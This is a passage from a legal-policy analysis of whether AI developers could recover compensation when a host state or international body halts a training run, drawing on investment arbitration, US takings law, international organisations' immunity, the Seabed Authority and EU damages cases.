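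Suppose the same developer trains the same model in Virginia, and the US Commerce Department enforces the halt. An investment treaty does not let a company sue its own government, so the developer has to rely on American law. A South Korean pension fund with shares in the developer might try a claim against the United States under the trade agreement, which counts shares as investments. But the US government has long argued that shareholders cannot claim for a loss suffered by the company.

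A developer might also try to gain treaty protection by placing its business under a company in another country. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in 2011, when Australia was about to require plain cigarette packets, and then sued under the treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The arbitrators dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse, because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company reorganised. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Dispute* (2026) advises data-centre investors to consider treaty protection while structuring an investment, before any dispute arises.

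Developers that rent their chips are in a weaker position than those that own them. Arbitrators generally expect an investment to involve a contribution, some risk and a certain duration, and some also ask whether it helps the host state's economy. In *Salini v Morocco*, which gave this test its name, the tribunal suggested a minimum of two to five years. A data centre would easily pass, but a three-month lease of somebody else's cluster might not. Lightfoot and colleagues think long-term service contracts could qualify.

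### Expropriation

Investment treaties require states to pay for expropriation. Expropriation can be direct, as when a state seizes a factory, or indirect, as when the owner keeps the factory but a state measure destroys nearly all of its value. A developer would keep its chips and its checkpoint after a halt, so it would have to argue that the halt was an indirect expropriation.

*S.D. Myers v Canada* shows how difficult it is to prove expropriation when the measure is temporary. S.D. Myers, an Ohio company, wanted to collect Canadian waste containing PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment, and destroy it in the United States. Canada closed the border to this waste for about 16 months from November 1995. The company won its case on other grounds, but the arbitrators rejected the expropriation claim. They wrote that expropriation usually means a lasting loss of the owner's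 rights, and that here "an opportunity was delayed."

A developer could reply that a halted model, unlike old electrical waste, might be worth almost nothing after 16 months. This reply is stronger if the arbitrators treat the checkpoint as the investment, since the developer may have lost nearly all of its value, than if they treat the data centre as the investment, where the loss is only partial because the centre can train another model. According to Lightfoot and colleagues, no tribunal has yet decided whether data can be a protected investment in its own right. A checkpoint would raise a similar question.

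*Chemtura v Canada* (2010) suggests that arbitrators would take the broader view. Chemtura, an American company, sold seed treatments containing the pesticide lindane until Canada ended their registration over health concerns. The arbitrators compared the lost sales with the whole business of Chemtura's Canadian subsidiary and found that the loss was too small for Canada's action to count as an expropriation.

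They gave a second reason, which would apply even to a much larger loss. Under the police powers doctrine, genuine and non-discriminatory regulation for public welfare is normally not a taking that requires compensation. The tribunal in *Methanex v United States* had applied the same idea in 2005, after California banned a petrol additive that was leaking into drinking water. Methanex, a Canadian company that made an ingredient of the additive, claimed about $970 million, recovered nothing and had to pay about $4 million towards the costs of the United States and the tribunal.

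The *Methanex* tribunal allowed one exception, which applies when a government has specifically promised an investor that it will not regulate in this way. South Korea might make such a promise to attract a data centre, and its investment ministry may not consider halt orders when it does. A host state that expects to enforce halt orders should therefore mention them in its investment contracts.

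The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea includes its own version of the police powers doctrine, under which non-discriminatory regulation to protect public health, safety or the environment is not an indirect expropriation except in rare circumstances. The developer near Seoul would probably have to show that its halt was extremely severe or disproportionate. A permanent ban on finishing the model, imposed after a vague warning, might meet that standard.

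### Fair and equitable treatment

Fair and equitable treatment is a looser standard, and Lightfoot and colleagues expect it to be central in technology disputes. Roughly, a state must not act arbitrarily, deny investors a fair procedure or go back on assurances it gave them. Some treaties set a broad independent standard, while others, including the US-Korean agreement, require only the minimum treatment that customary international law gives every foreigner. Proving that a state fell below that minimum is difficult.

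An order can be unlawful under domestic law without breaching the minimum standard. Hesse's order was unlawful in Germany because the state failed to hear RWE, but arbitrators applying the minimum standard would ask whether the whole episode was seriously unfair, including any later chance RWE had to put its case. In *Chemtura*, a Canadian review board criticised the pesticide agency's original assessment. The agency then carried out a new one, and the arbitrators counted that in Canada's favour.

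Arbitrators have been even less willing to correct a regulator's science. The *Chemtura* tribunal examined whether the agency had followed a proper scientific process in good faith, and declined to decide whether it was right about lindane. In the nerve-agent example, the developer should therefore focus on the evaluators' unread logs. An argument that the model was harmless would be much weaker, because it challenges the body's conclusion rather than its process. The argument about process also becomes weaker if the body reads the logs as soon as the developer complains.

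*Philip Morris v Uruguay* (2016) suggests that a developer would have almost no chance of winning compensation merely because a halt order proved unnecessary. Uruguay had required health warnings on 80 percent of each cigarette packet. It had also limited each brand to one variety, so that smokers would not think "light" cigarettes were safer. A majority of the arbitrators held that the single-variety rule was a reasonable attempt to deal with a real problem when Uruguay adopted it, and they did not need to decide whether it had worked. Gary Born, dissenting, thought the rule was arbitrary and that officials had barely studied it.

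The same case would help a host state that enforces a halt without seeing the evidence. The arbitrators accepted that a small country like Uruguay could rely on the evidence behind the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty and did not need local studies. South Korea could similarly say that it relied on the international body's evaluators. If the evaluators were at fault, the developer would have to claim against the body, which may be immune from suit.

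The developer would have its best claim under this heading if the state gave an approval and later withdrew it. WilmerHale notes that tribunals have found against states where a local government refused permits that other authorities had led an investor to expect. After Spain cut the generous electricity prices it had offered renewable energy companies, investors brought more than 50 claims, and several tribunals agreed that Spain had frustrated their legitimate expectations.

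A release at a hold point could create an expectation of this kind. Suppose the South Korean regulator releases the run in writing and the developer commits another $200 million to it. A week later, the regulator halts the run without new evidence. This halt would be much harder to defend than one based on a new test result. The regulator could protect itself by stating in every release that new evidence may lead to a halt.

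### Discrimination

S.D. Myers won mainly because Canada had discriminated against it. Canada said it had closed the border to protect health and the environment, but the arbitrators found that its main aim was to keep the waste business for Canadian companies. They accepted that Canada could legitimately want a domestic industry able to handle the waste, but it could have supported that industry with subsidies or government contracts without shutting out an American competitor. In 2002 they awarded the company about 6 million Canadian dollars plus interest.

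To win a similar case, the developer near Seoul would need to show that South Korea treated it worse than a South Korean developer in like circumstances. The claim would be strong if the ministry halted the American run but let a comparable South Korean run continue. If the South Korean run used a tenth of the computation, the ministry could argue that the two developers were not in like circumstances. Methanex lost on this point because California treated American producers of the same chemical the same way.

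An international order makes discrimination harder to prove against the host state, because the international body chose the target. The developer would look for choices that South Korea made itself, such as voting for the halt in the body's council, or reporting the American run but not the local one. Internal documents helped S.D. Myers show what Canadian officials wanted, so a minister's email about giving a national champion time to catch up could matter more than any test of the model.

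### The security defence

Many investment treaties allow a state to protect its essential security with measures that would otherwise break the treaty. Two cases about the same cancelled satellite contract show how unpredictable this defence can be.

In 2005 Antrix, an Indian state-owned company, agreed to lease satellite capacity to another company, Devas. The government had the deal annulled in 2011, saying that the armed forces and other public services needed the radio spectrum. Devas's shareholders in Mauritius brought one case, *CC/Devas v India*, and Deutsche Telekom, another investor, brought a second. White & Case reports that the *Devas* tribunal attributed 60 percent of the termination to essential security and reduced the damages accordingly, while the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal rejected the security defence entirely.

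India's treaty with Mauritius covered measures *directed to* protecting essential security, while its treaty with Germany covered them only to the extent *necessary*. India had both military and civilian purposes, which was easier to excuse under the Mauritius treaty. India still had to pay the Mauritian shareholders about $111 million plus interest for the share the tribunal did not attribute to security.

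A tribunal could divide spectrum between military and commercial users fairly easily, but it could not divide the decision to stop a training run in the same way. The method would be more useful if a host state used the halted chips. If South Korea stopped a run for safety and then assigned half of the idle cluster to its own ministries, the safety reason would justify stopping the run but not the ministries' use of the chips.

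The US-Korean agreement gives the state much more protection. Its security exception covers any measure that a government *considers* necessary for its essential security, and a footnote requires arbitrators to find that the exception applies whenever a government invokes it in an investor's case. South Korea could defeat the developer's claim by invoking the exception, even if the halt had been a mistake. It might hesitate to invoke it against an American company, because the United States could respond outside the arbitration.

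States sometimes pay to avoid such arguments. When the UK excluded the Chinese company CGN from the Sizewell nuclear project, it paid the company £100 million, which may have prevented an expropriation claim, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors*.

*Huawei v Sweden* may produce the next important ruling on technology and security. Sweden's telecoms regulator barred companies in its 5G auction from using Huawei equipment in the new networks and required them to remove it from their older networks by 2025. Huawei brought the case in January 2022 under a treaty between China and Sweden. According to UNCTAD's *Sweden*, it claims 5.2 billion kronor (about $569 million) for discrimination, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation.

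The arbitrators heard the case in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set a June 2025 deadline for both sides' final submissions. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an award. Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, who presides, also presided in *Chemtura*, where the regulator won. Huawei argues that its exclusion was arbitrary and disproportionate, while Sweden says it was in line with the EU's recommended 5G security measures. A ruling on Sweden's argument would help show how far a state can rely on an international recommendation. A halt order would be binding, so a state that carried one out should have a stronger argument than Sweden's.

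### Does obeying an international order excuse the state?

A state cannot normally justify breaching one treaty by citing its obligations under another. If South Korea has promised the United States that it will protect American investors, and then joins a treaty that requires it to halt training runs, it is bound by both. Its promises to the United States are unaffected unless the United States has also joined the halt treaty. In that case the halt treaty, as the later of the two, prevails between them where the treaties conflict.

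Article 103 of the UN Charter is the main exception. If a UN member's obligations under the Charter conflict with its obligations under any other international agreement, the Charter obligations prevail. In a provisional ruling in 1992, in a dispute between Libya and the United States, the International Court of Justice accepted that this covers binding decisions of the Security Council. A halt order from an ordinary treaty organisation would override an investment treaty in this way only if the Security Council required states to obey it, and any of the five permanent members could veto that.

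Even Article 103 might not free the state from paying compensation, because it applies only where two obligations conflict. A state can halt a training run and still compensate the developer, so a duty to compensate for expropriation does not clearly conflict with a duty to halt. Article 103 would help the state more against a claim of unfair treatment, in which the investor argues that the state should never have acted as it did.

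Canada tried a version of this defence in *S.D. Myers*, arguing that an international convention on hazardous waste supported the border closure. The arbitrators pointed out that the convention let countries make their own arrangements for moving waste across borders, and that Canada had such an arrangement with the United States. The defence is weak when a state could have met its international obligation in other ways.

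European human rights law has been more favourable to states that had no choice. In 1993 Ireland impounded an aircraft that a Turkish company, Bosphorus Airways, had leased from the Yugoslav state airline. Bosphorus had done nothing wrong, but EU rules that implemented UN sanctions required Ireland to seize it. The company lost most of a four-year lease. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights held that Ireland had not violated the company's property rights.

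The court presumed that a state acts properly when it merely carries out its duties as a member of an organisation that protects rights about as well as the European Convention does. A company can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection in its case was manifestly deficient. Norway, which is bound by the same convention, could not count on the presumption under the MIRI drafts, because they give a developer no hearing and no court. Host states therefore have a financial reason to want a proper appeal inside the international body, since it would make compensation claims much easier to defend.

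### Companies halted at home

The developer in Virginia would start with the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. The Supreme Court has considered for decades whether a temporary restriction can be a taking, mostly in disputes about land.

In *First English* (1987), Los Angeles County had banned building on land where a flood had destroyed a church's campground. The US Supreme Court held that if a regulation takes all use of a property, the government must pay for the period when it was in force, even if it later drops the regulation. So if a state halted a run by mistake and the halt was a taking, the state could not avoid paying by lifting the order. But the court had only assumed that the ban was a taking. When the case went back to California, an appeal court there found that the ban wasn't a taking, partly because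 it protected lives and was an interim measure.

The court dealt with temporary bans more directly in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002). A planning agency had stopped landowners from building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it planned how to protect the water. The owners argued that a total ban was automatically a taking for as long as it lasted. The court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that judges must weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and must consider the property over its whole life, not only the months of the ban. The majority added that a ban of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

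By this standard, a claim over a four-month halt would be weak, and one over Anthropic's 18 days in June 2026 would be even weaker. The developer could again reply that four months may be most of a model's commercial life, an argument no court seems to have tested. *Central Eureka Mining* (1958) would still count against the developer, and it concerned an order that resembles a halt more closely than a building ban does. During the Second World War, the US government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers would move to more useful mines. The Supreme Court held that the owners were not entitled to compensation because the government had not taken over the mines or used them itself.

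A developer may struggle to get compensation if the order was unlawful. American courts treat only authorized government actions as takings, so if officials acted wholly outside their powers, a judge may cancel the order without awarding compensation for a taking. The developer could try a negligence claim, but the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some suits against the US government, excludes claims over officials' policy judgments.

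Other countries may be more generous. In June 2026 a Danish court ordered the state to pay the telecoms company TDC NET 80 million kroner, about $12 million (Xu 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). Authorities had ordered the company in 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from part of its fibre network on security grounds. The court held that the order was an expropriation under the Danish constitution because TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011, the order in practice forced it to replace the whole network, and the authorities had aimed the order at TDC NET specifically.

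A halt order is also usually aimed at one company, so a Danish developer could cite this judgment. Its case would be stronger if the state made it delete a checkpoint than if it only had to wait, because TDC NET had to replace its equipment permanently. TDC NET asked for 195 million kroner and was awarded about 41 percent of that. As a Danish company suing Denmark, it could not have used an investment treaty, yet it has a judgment for compensation while Huawei is still waiting for a ruling in Sweden.

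### How long do treaty claims take, and what do they cost?

Vattenfall's case took unusually long, more than nine years, but treaty claims are generally slow. UNCTAD's list includes six claims by Swedish investors that reached an award.

| Case | Begun | Award | Claimed | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Swembalt v Latvia* | 1999 | 2000 | $2.8 million | $2.5 million |
| *Nykomb v Latvia* | 2001 | 2003 | $12.3 million | $2.9 million |
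| *Micula v Romania (I)* | 2005 | 2013 | $833 million | $116 million |
| *Micula v Romania (II)* | 2014 | 2020 | $2.1 billion | Nothing |
| *Hydro Energy v Spain* | 2015 | 2020 | $149 million | $36 million |
| *EcoDevelopment v Tanzania* | 2017 | 2022 | Not available | $165 million |

The four cases begun since 2005 took about five to eight years. Each was followed by an attempt to annul the award, which in *Hydro Energy* lasted until March 2023. The sample is small, and none of the cases concerned an emergency stop, but a developer halted today should probably not expect money before the early 2030s.

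A 2021 study for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and the law firm Allen & Overy put the average cost of a case at about $6.4 million for the investor and $4.7 million for the state, plus about $1 million for the tribunal. The loser may have to pay part of the winner's costs. Philip Morris, which had claimed about $22 million from Uruguay, lost and had to pay $7 million towards the state's costs. Such sums would be minor for a frontier developer but significant for a small host state.

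### Would the threat of claims deter halts?

Critics of investment arbitration argue that it discourages governments from regulating, even when they would win the case. They usually cite New Zealand, which said in 2013 that it might delay its tobacco plain-packaging law until the legal challenges to Australia's law were over, and passed the law only in 2016. A host state considering a halt would have only hours to decide, so it could not wait for another country's case to finish.

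The risk of compensation claims also gives states a reason to let runs continue. If South Korea stops a harmless run, the developer may sue it for billions of dollars, but foreign investors have no comparable claim if it lets a dangerous run continue, and the people harmed may live in other countries. A cautious finance ministry would therefore prefer to ask the international body for more evidence, which would be a mistake if the body is right that the run is dangerous.

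Defenders of arbitration reply that states win when they regulate honestly. Australia kept its packaging law in force throughout the case against it, and Uruguay kept its warnings. The prospect of a claim may even improve how a state carries out a halt, since a ministry that expects to defend itself has a reason to record its evidence and treat foreign and local developers alike. Lightfoot and colleagues also found relatively few treaty claims by technology companies so far, and suggest these companies generally prefer to settle.

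The reply is more convincing about how cases end than about whether ministers will fear them. A minister cannot know in advance that the state will win, and the two satellite cases show that even good lawyers could not have told India how far its security defence would succeed. But the fear should be manageable, because the international body would normally have made the decision already. A treaty that sets out in advance who will pay would probably reassure host states more than a list of cases that other regulators won.

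### Drafting around the problem

States that want to limit claims can exclude some subjects from arbitration. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, lets its members deny investors arbitration over tobacco control measures. States could write a similar exception into their treaties for measures that enforce a halt order. But a state with 40 treaties would have to amend each one, and a developer with subsidiaries in several countries might be able to bring a claim under one that the state missed.

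It would be quicker for the halt treaty itself to bar claims. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council told states in 1991 to block claims by Iraq, and by people and companies there, over contracts disrupted by the sanctions. A clause like this protects private companies as well as governments. In the Norwegian example, it could stop the developer from suing the data-centre company for cutting off its access to chips.

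A clause in an ordinary treaty would bind only the states that join, so an investor from a non-member state could still sue. But members can give up their own investors' rights, as 23 EU states did in 2020 when they agreed to end their investment treaties with one another, including the clauses that would have protected existing investments for years afterwards.

A complete bar on claims would also protect a state that used the order as a pretext for other actions. The drafters could instead bar only claims over actions the order strictly required. The developer could still sue if officials switched off the wrong cluster, kept the chips or went on blocking the run after the body had allowed it to resume. Courts would accept the bar more readily if the developer could take its complaint about the order to another forum.

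At UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, governments are negotiating a replacement for arbitration panels. UNCITRAL's *Possible reform of investor-State dispute settlement (ISDS)* (2025) contains a draft statute for a standing mechanism with two levels, a Dispute Tribunal and an Appeals Tribunal. Participating states would elect the members of both. The draft's preamble mentions concerns about high costs, long cases and inconsistent decisions. An appeals tribunal might have reconciled the two rulings against India, or at least explained why they differed.

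The negotiators have since split the mechanism into two permanent tribunals with separate statutes, and they plan to finish in 2027, according to the Russian research centre ICLRC's *Progress of ISDS Reform*. IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* reports that they have put off discussing how to calculate damages. That is the most important omission for a halted developer, because its losses are so hard to price.

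## Could the international body itself be made to pay?

A developer that cannot recover its losses from the host state might sue the international body that ordered the halt. National courts would normally refuse to hear the case because international organisations have immunity. The developer's chances would therefore depend on what the member states had agreed in the treaty. States have agreed in advance that at least two organisations that regulate companies directly, the International Seabed Authority and the European Union, can be held liable. No company appears to have claimed damages from the Seabed Authority yet, and the EU has paid companies far less than they asked for.

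### Immunity in national courts

An international organisation works on its members' territory and spends money they all contribute. If it had no immunity, a judge in one country could block a decision the other members had voted for, or award their money to a local company. This would be a real risk for a body that halts training runs, since the claimant might be one of the most valuable companies in the judge's country.

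European judges accept immunity but consider whether the claimant has another remedy. In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), two British contractors at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt claimed that German labour law had made them the agency's employees. The German courts dismissed the claim because the agency had immunity. The European Court of Human Rights found that this did not violate the contractors' right to a court. An important factor was that they had reasonable alternative means of protecting their rights, since they could go to the agency's own appeals board or sue the firms that had hired them out.

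The Canadian developer with a halted run in Norway could cite this judgment in a Norwegian court. If the halt treaty gave developers no tribunal, as in MIRI's drafts, the developer could argue that immunity left it with no remedy. But the European court weakened this argument in 2013. Dutch courts had refused to hear a case against the UN by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, and the European court upheld the UN's immunity even though the relatives had no other way to sue it. The court relied partly on the Security Council's special role in keeping the peace, so an ordinary treaty organisation might get less protection.

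The US Supreme Court limited immunity in a different way in *Jam v International Finance Corporation* (2019). The corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for lending to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Local fishermen and farmers sued it in Washington over the pollution. A 1945 law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity then, but US courts now hear suits over their commercial activities. The court held, by seven votes to one, that international organisations' immunity had shrunk in the same way.

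This ruling would probably not help a developer halted in Virginia. Ordering a company to stop training is an exercise of public power, unlike making a loan, which any bank can do. American law also allows some claims against foreign governments for damage to property in the United States, but not over discretionary decisions. The 1945 law is only a default, so a halt treaty could give the body broader immunity. Lower courts later dismissed the Indian claimants' case, finding that it was essentially about conduct in India.

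The failed suit over cholera in Haiti shows that an international organisation can keep its immunity even when it does not provide a remedy it promised. UN peacekeepers from Nepal brought the disease to the country in October 2010, and sewage from their base contaminated a river. Nearly 10,000 people died. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity but also requires it to provide some way of settling private claims. In 2013 the UN refused to consider the victims' claims because it thought this would involve reviewing political and policy matters. The victims sued in New York, arguing that the UN had lost its immunity by not providing a way to settle their claims. A trial judge rejected this argument in 2015, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2016.

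The UN later apologised and announced a $400 million programme for Haiti, to be funded mainly by voluntary donations, but donors gave only a small fraction of that. A developer therefore has little reason to trust a treaty clause that only requires the body to set up a claims procedure later. If the body never set one up, national courts might still refuse to hear the claim.

### Do the member states answer for the body's debts?

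In principle, international law holds organisations responsible for their wrongs. The International Law Commission, a UN group of legal experts, finished draft articles on the subject in 2011. Under these, an organisation that breaches an international obligation must make full reparation, including for lost profits that the claimant can prove. It can also be responsible for ordering its members to do something that it could not lawfully do itself. An AI body might therefore remain responsible even though Norwegian officials carried out its order.

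The draft articles are not a treaty and do not create a court. They deal mainly with duties that an organisation owes to states and other organisations. They leave open the possibility that a company has rights of its own, but those rights would have to come from elsewhere, most likely the halt treaty.

The draft articles give an injured party little claim on the members' own money. A state is not responsible for an organisation's wrong merely because it is a member. The state must have accepted responsibility towards the injured party, or led that party to rely on the state's responsibility. Members should give the organisation the means to pay its debts, but only as far as the organisation's rules require.

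The International Tin Council, an organisation of states that bought tin to support its price, ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member states in London, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that only the council was liable for the debts. The states eventually paid £182.5 million to settle the matter, more because of political pressure than legal compulsion.

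### The Seabed Authority's power to stop a contractor

The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, is a useful model for an AI body because it deals directly with private companies. A company that wants to explore for minerals needs a contract with the Authority and a state to sponsor it.

Article 162(2)(w) of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) allows the Council of the International Seabed Authority to issue emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, including "orders for the suspension or adjustment of operations". A commission of technical experts can recommend such an order, and the Council must give the recommendation priority.

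The emergency clause sets no standard of evidence. By contrast, the next clause lets the Council close an area to mining only where "substantial evidence" indicates a risk of serious harm. A contractor would therefore struggle to argue that the Council had issued an emergency order on too little evidence. A developer would face the same difficulty under an AI treaty that copied the emergency clause.

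The Authority has much less freedom to punish a contractor. Under Article 18 of Annex III, it may suspend or end a contract only if the contractor has committed serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, or has defied a final court ruling. It must also give the contractor a reasonable opportunity to use its legal remedies before carrying out the penalty. Emergency orders, however, can take effect at once.

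There appears to be no public record of the Council issuing an emergency order against a contractor. It has had little occasion to, because nobody has yet begun mining the deep seabed commercially.

### What a stopped contractor could claim

Article 178 gives the Authority immunity from legal process unless it expressly waives this in a particular case. In exchange, Article 187 lets contractors sue it before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a group of judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. A contractor does not need its sponsoring state to bring the case, although that state may take part.

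Article 22 of Annex III makes the Authority liable for damage caused by its wrongful acts in using its powers or carrying out its functions. It pays only for the actual damage, and the judges take into account any contribution by the contractor. Under a similar rule, a developer that delayed handing over its test logs could expect a smaller award.

The Authority is also liable if its staff disclose a contractor's industrial secrets. This liability might matter more for AI than for mining, because an AI body's inspectors would see training code and perhaps checkpoints. A leak could cost a developer far more than a few weeks' pause in training.

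Article 189 limits what the judges may review. They can decide whether the Authority exceeded or misused its powers or broke its obligations to the contractor, and can award damages for such a breach. They may not rule on how it uses its discretion, replace its judgment with their own, or declare its regulations invalid.

If an AI treaty copied these articles, the developer would have a good claim when the body's director signed a halt order that only the council could issue. It would have almost no claim when a properly made order later proved unnecessary, because the body would have done nothing wrongful. The nerve-agent test would be the hardest case, where the council voted without anyone having read the evaluators' logs. The body would argue that weighing the evidence was within its discretion, so the developer would do better to complain that it never saw the logs and so could not reply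 to them.

### The first cases against the Authority

The Chamber received its first contentious cases only in June 2026, and they concerned this distinction between discretion and fair procedure. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), that hold exploration contracts from the Authority. In 2025 the company applied to the United States, which has not joined the convention, for permission to mine in international waters. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports that observers saw this as an attempt to sidestep the Authority. President Trump had ordered US agencies in April 2025 to make such mining easier, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

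The Council responded in July 2025 by starting an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The ruling in TOML's case, ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), describes what followed. In March 2026 the Authority told TOML that the contractor required "specific attention" for possible non-compliance. The Authority asked, among other things, whether TOML had shared its exploration data with outsiders. TOML asked which procedure applied and what legal basis the questions had. The chair of the technical commission replied that she couldn't take a position until the commission had met. The deadline for TOML's answers, 31 May, fell before that meeting.

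NORI and TOML sued on 5 June. The Authority argued that Article 189 barred TOML's case because sending questions to a contractor was an exercise of discretion. On 18 July the judges unanimously disagreed. They accepted that they could not decide whether TOML deserved investigation, but held that the Authority had no discretion over whether to follow due process. *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) concludes that Article 189 prevents judges from substituting their own discretion for the Authority's but still allows them to review its procedure.

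The ruling was provisional, and the judges may still change their minds about their jurisdiction. But it gives a stopped company a way around a clause that seems at first reading to protect almost everything a regulator does. A halt treaty with similar wording might leave a developer more room to sue than its drafters intended.

The parties also disagreed about whether money could repair the harm. The Authority said urgent measures were unnecessary because TOML could lose only revenue, which it could recover later as compensation. TOML replied that it was protecting a right to a fair procedure. The judges agreed with TOML that money may not make up for losing the chance to take part in a decision. They ordered the Authority to explain its procedure and questions, so that TOML could respond within a reasonable time. They did not grant TOML's request to suspend the inquiry. TOML had not claimed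 damages.

TOML may not gain much from this victory. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the Council told its commission to provide the information by the end of the second part of its next annual session. If that session follows this year's calendar, the deadline will fall in July 2027. TOML's 15-year contract expires on 11 January 2027, so unless the Council extends it, the information could arrive six months too late. NORI did better, as the Council extended its contract by five years on 20 July, two days before it was due to expire.

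The Metals Company may also get a seabed mining permit from the US government. It expects a decision on its application by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). A developer halted by an AI body might likewise try to move its checkpoint to a country outside the treaty. If it could, it might have little reason to spend years on a damages claim.

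### Who would fund an award against the Authority?

A contractor that won damages might have trouble collecting them. Under the United Nations convention, members' contributions pay the Authority's administrative expenses, which also have first claim on its other funds. The convention lists some possible uses for what remains, such as sharing it among states, but does not mention damages. Under Article 174, the member states are not liable for the Authority's debts.

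The Authority also struggles to collect what its members already owe. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 49 members, more than a quarter of the total, were at least two years behind with their contributions, and six had never paid anything.

Enforcement is uncertain too. Final rulings on the rights of the Authority and its contractors are enforceable in every member state, but the Authority's property has immunity unless the Authority waives it. The convention does not specify which rule prevails if a contractor with an unpaid award tries to seize the Authority's bank account.

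### European Union damages law

The EU does not have this funding problem, because its annual budget is well over €100 billion. Its treaties make it liable for damage its institutions cause, and companies can sue it in its own courts. A company that the EU has wrongly stopped would mainly struggle to meet the legal test for liability.

The claimant must show that an institution broke a rule meant to protect people or companies like the claimant, that the breach was "sufficiently serious", and that it directly caused an actual loss. In *Bergaderm* (2000), the EU's highest court explained that a breach is normally serious enough if the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion. If the institution had little or no discretion, an ordinary breach of the rule may be enough.

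The European Commission, the EU's executive, has broad discretion when it decides whether a merger would harm competition. In 1999 it blocked the British travel company Airtours from buying a rival, First Choice. A court annulled the decision in 2002 because the Commission's economic analysis was badly flawed. Airtours, by then called MyTravel, sued for damages and lost in 2008. The judges held that the errors were not serious enough to justify damages, given how complex such decisions are. They also worried that a regulator made to pay too readily would become afraid to act.

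An AI body would make the same argument about a flawed dangerous-capability test. Under the EU's approach, a court could cancel a halt order because of an error that isn't serious enough to entitle the developer to compensation.

Companies have had more success seeking compensation when the Commission broke a clear procedural duty. Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, had already bought almost all the shares of its rival Legrand when the Commission blocked the merger in October 2001. A court annulled the decision a year later, partly because the Commission had relied on an objection it had not properly put to Schneider. By then Schneider had agreed to sell Legrand. It completed the sale in December 2002 and claimed about €1.66 billion in damages from the Commission.

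In 2007 a lower EU court found that the breach was sufficiently serious. It awarded Schneider the cost of taking part in a second merger review, and two-thirds of the price cut Schneider had given the buyer in return for delaying the sale. In 2009 the higher court cancelled the award for the price cut, which was the larger part, reasoning that Schneider had chosen to complete the sale when it could have waited for the result of the second review. Schneider kept only the award for its review costs, which the court set at €50,000.

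A developer with a halted run could easily make a similar mistake. It might give up its cluster after two months to save rent, sell the checkpoint, or start training a different model. These would be sensible ways to limit its losses, but the body could argue that the developer had chosen to abandon the run. A treaty could prevent this by stating that reasonable steps to reduce a loss do not defeat a claim.

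The American delivery company UPS had a different problem with causation. In January 2013 the Commission blocked its purchase of a Dutch rival, TNT, after estimating the effect on prices with a statistical model. The Commission had changed the model without showing UPS the final version. The courts annulled the decision for that reason, but FedEx had meanwhile bought TNT. UPS claimed about €1.74 billion. In 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, accepted that the breach was sufficiently serious but awarded nothing, because UPS had not proved that the Commission would have approved the merger if it had followed the rules.

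The developer in the nerve-agent case would face the same question. If the council had read the logs, it might have let training continue or paused the run for two weeks to repeat the test. If it would have paused the run, a four-month halt caused about three and a half months of wrongful delay. The developer would have to prove what the council would have done, and the council would hold most of the evidence.

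Sanctions cases are somewhat easier to win because the EU has little discretion over whether it needs evidence. In 2011 the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, froze the assets of Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian engineering company, alleging that it had supplied equipment to a nuclear site. The Council never produced evidence for this, and in 2014 the General Court annulled the listing. The judges found the breach sufficiently serious because the duty to support a listing with evidence left the Council no real choice. The higher court upheld the judgment in 2017.

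Even so, the company received only €50,000, for the damage to its reputation. It had claimed about €7.7 million, including for lost business with foreign partners, but did not convince the judges that the listing had caused those losses.

| Claimant | What the EU did | Claimed | Awarded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyTravel | Blocked a merger after flawed economic analysis | Over €500 million | Nothing | The errors were not serious enough |
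| Schneider Electric | Blocked a merger without putting an objection to the company properly | About €1.66 billion | €50,000 | The company chose to complete its sale of Legrand |
| UPS | Blocked a merger using a model the company had not seen | About €1.74 billion | Nothing | No proof that the merger would otherwise have gone ahead |
| Safa Nicu Sepahan | Froze assets without evidence | About €7.7 million | €50,000 | No adequate proof of lost business |

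Schneider received about 0.003 percent of its claim, and Safa Nicu Sepahan about 0.7 percent. Companies have an incentive to claim too much, so these ratios exaggerate how harsh the courts were. But three of these four claimants proved a sufficiently serious breach and still recovered almost nothing. They found it harder to prove what the breach had cost them than to prove that the regulator had done wrong.

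### What would make a claim payable?

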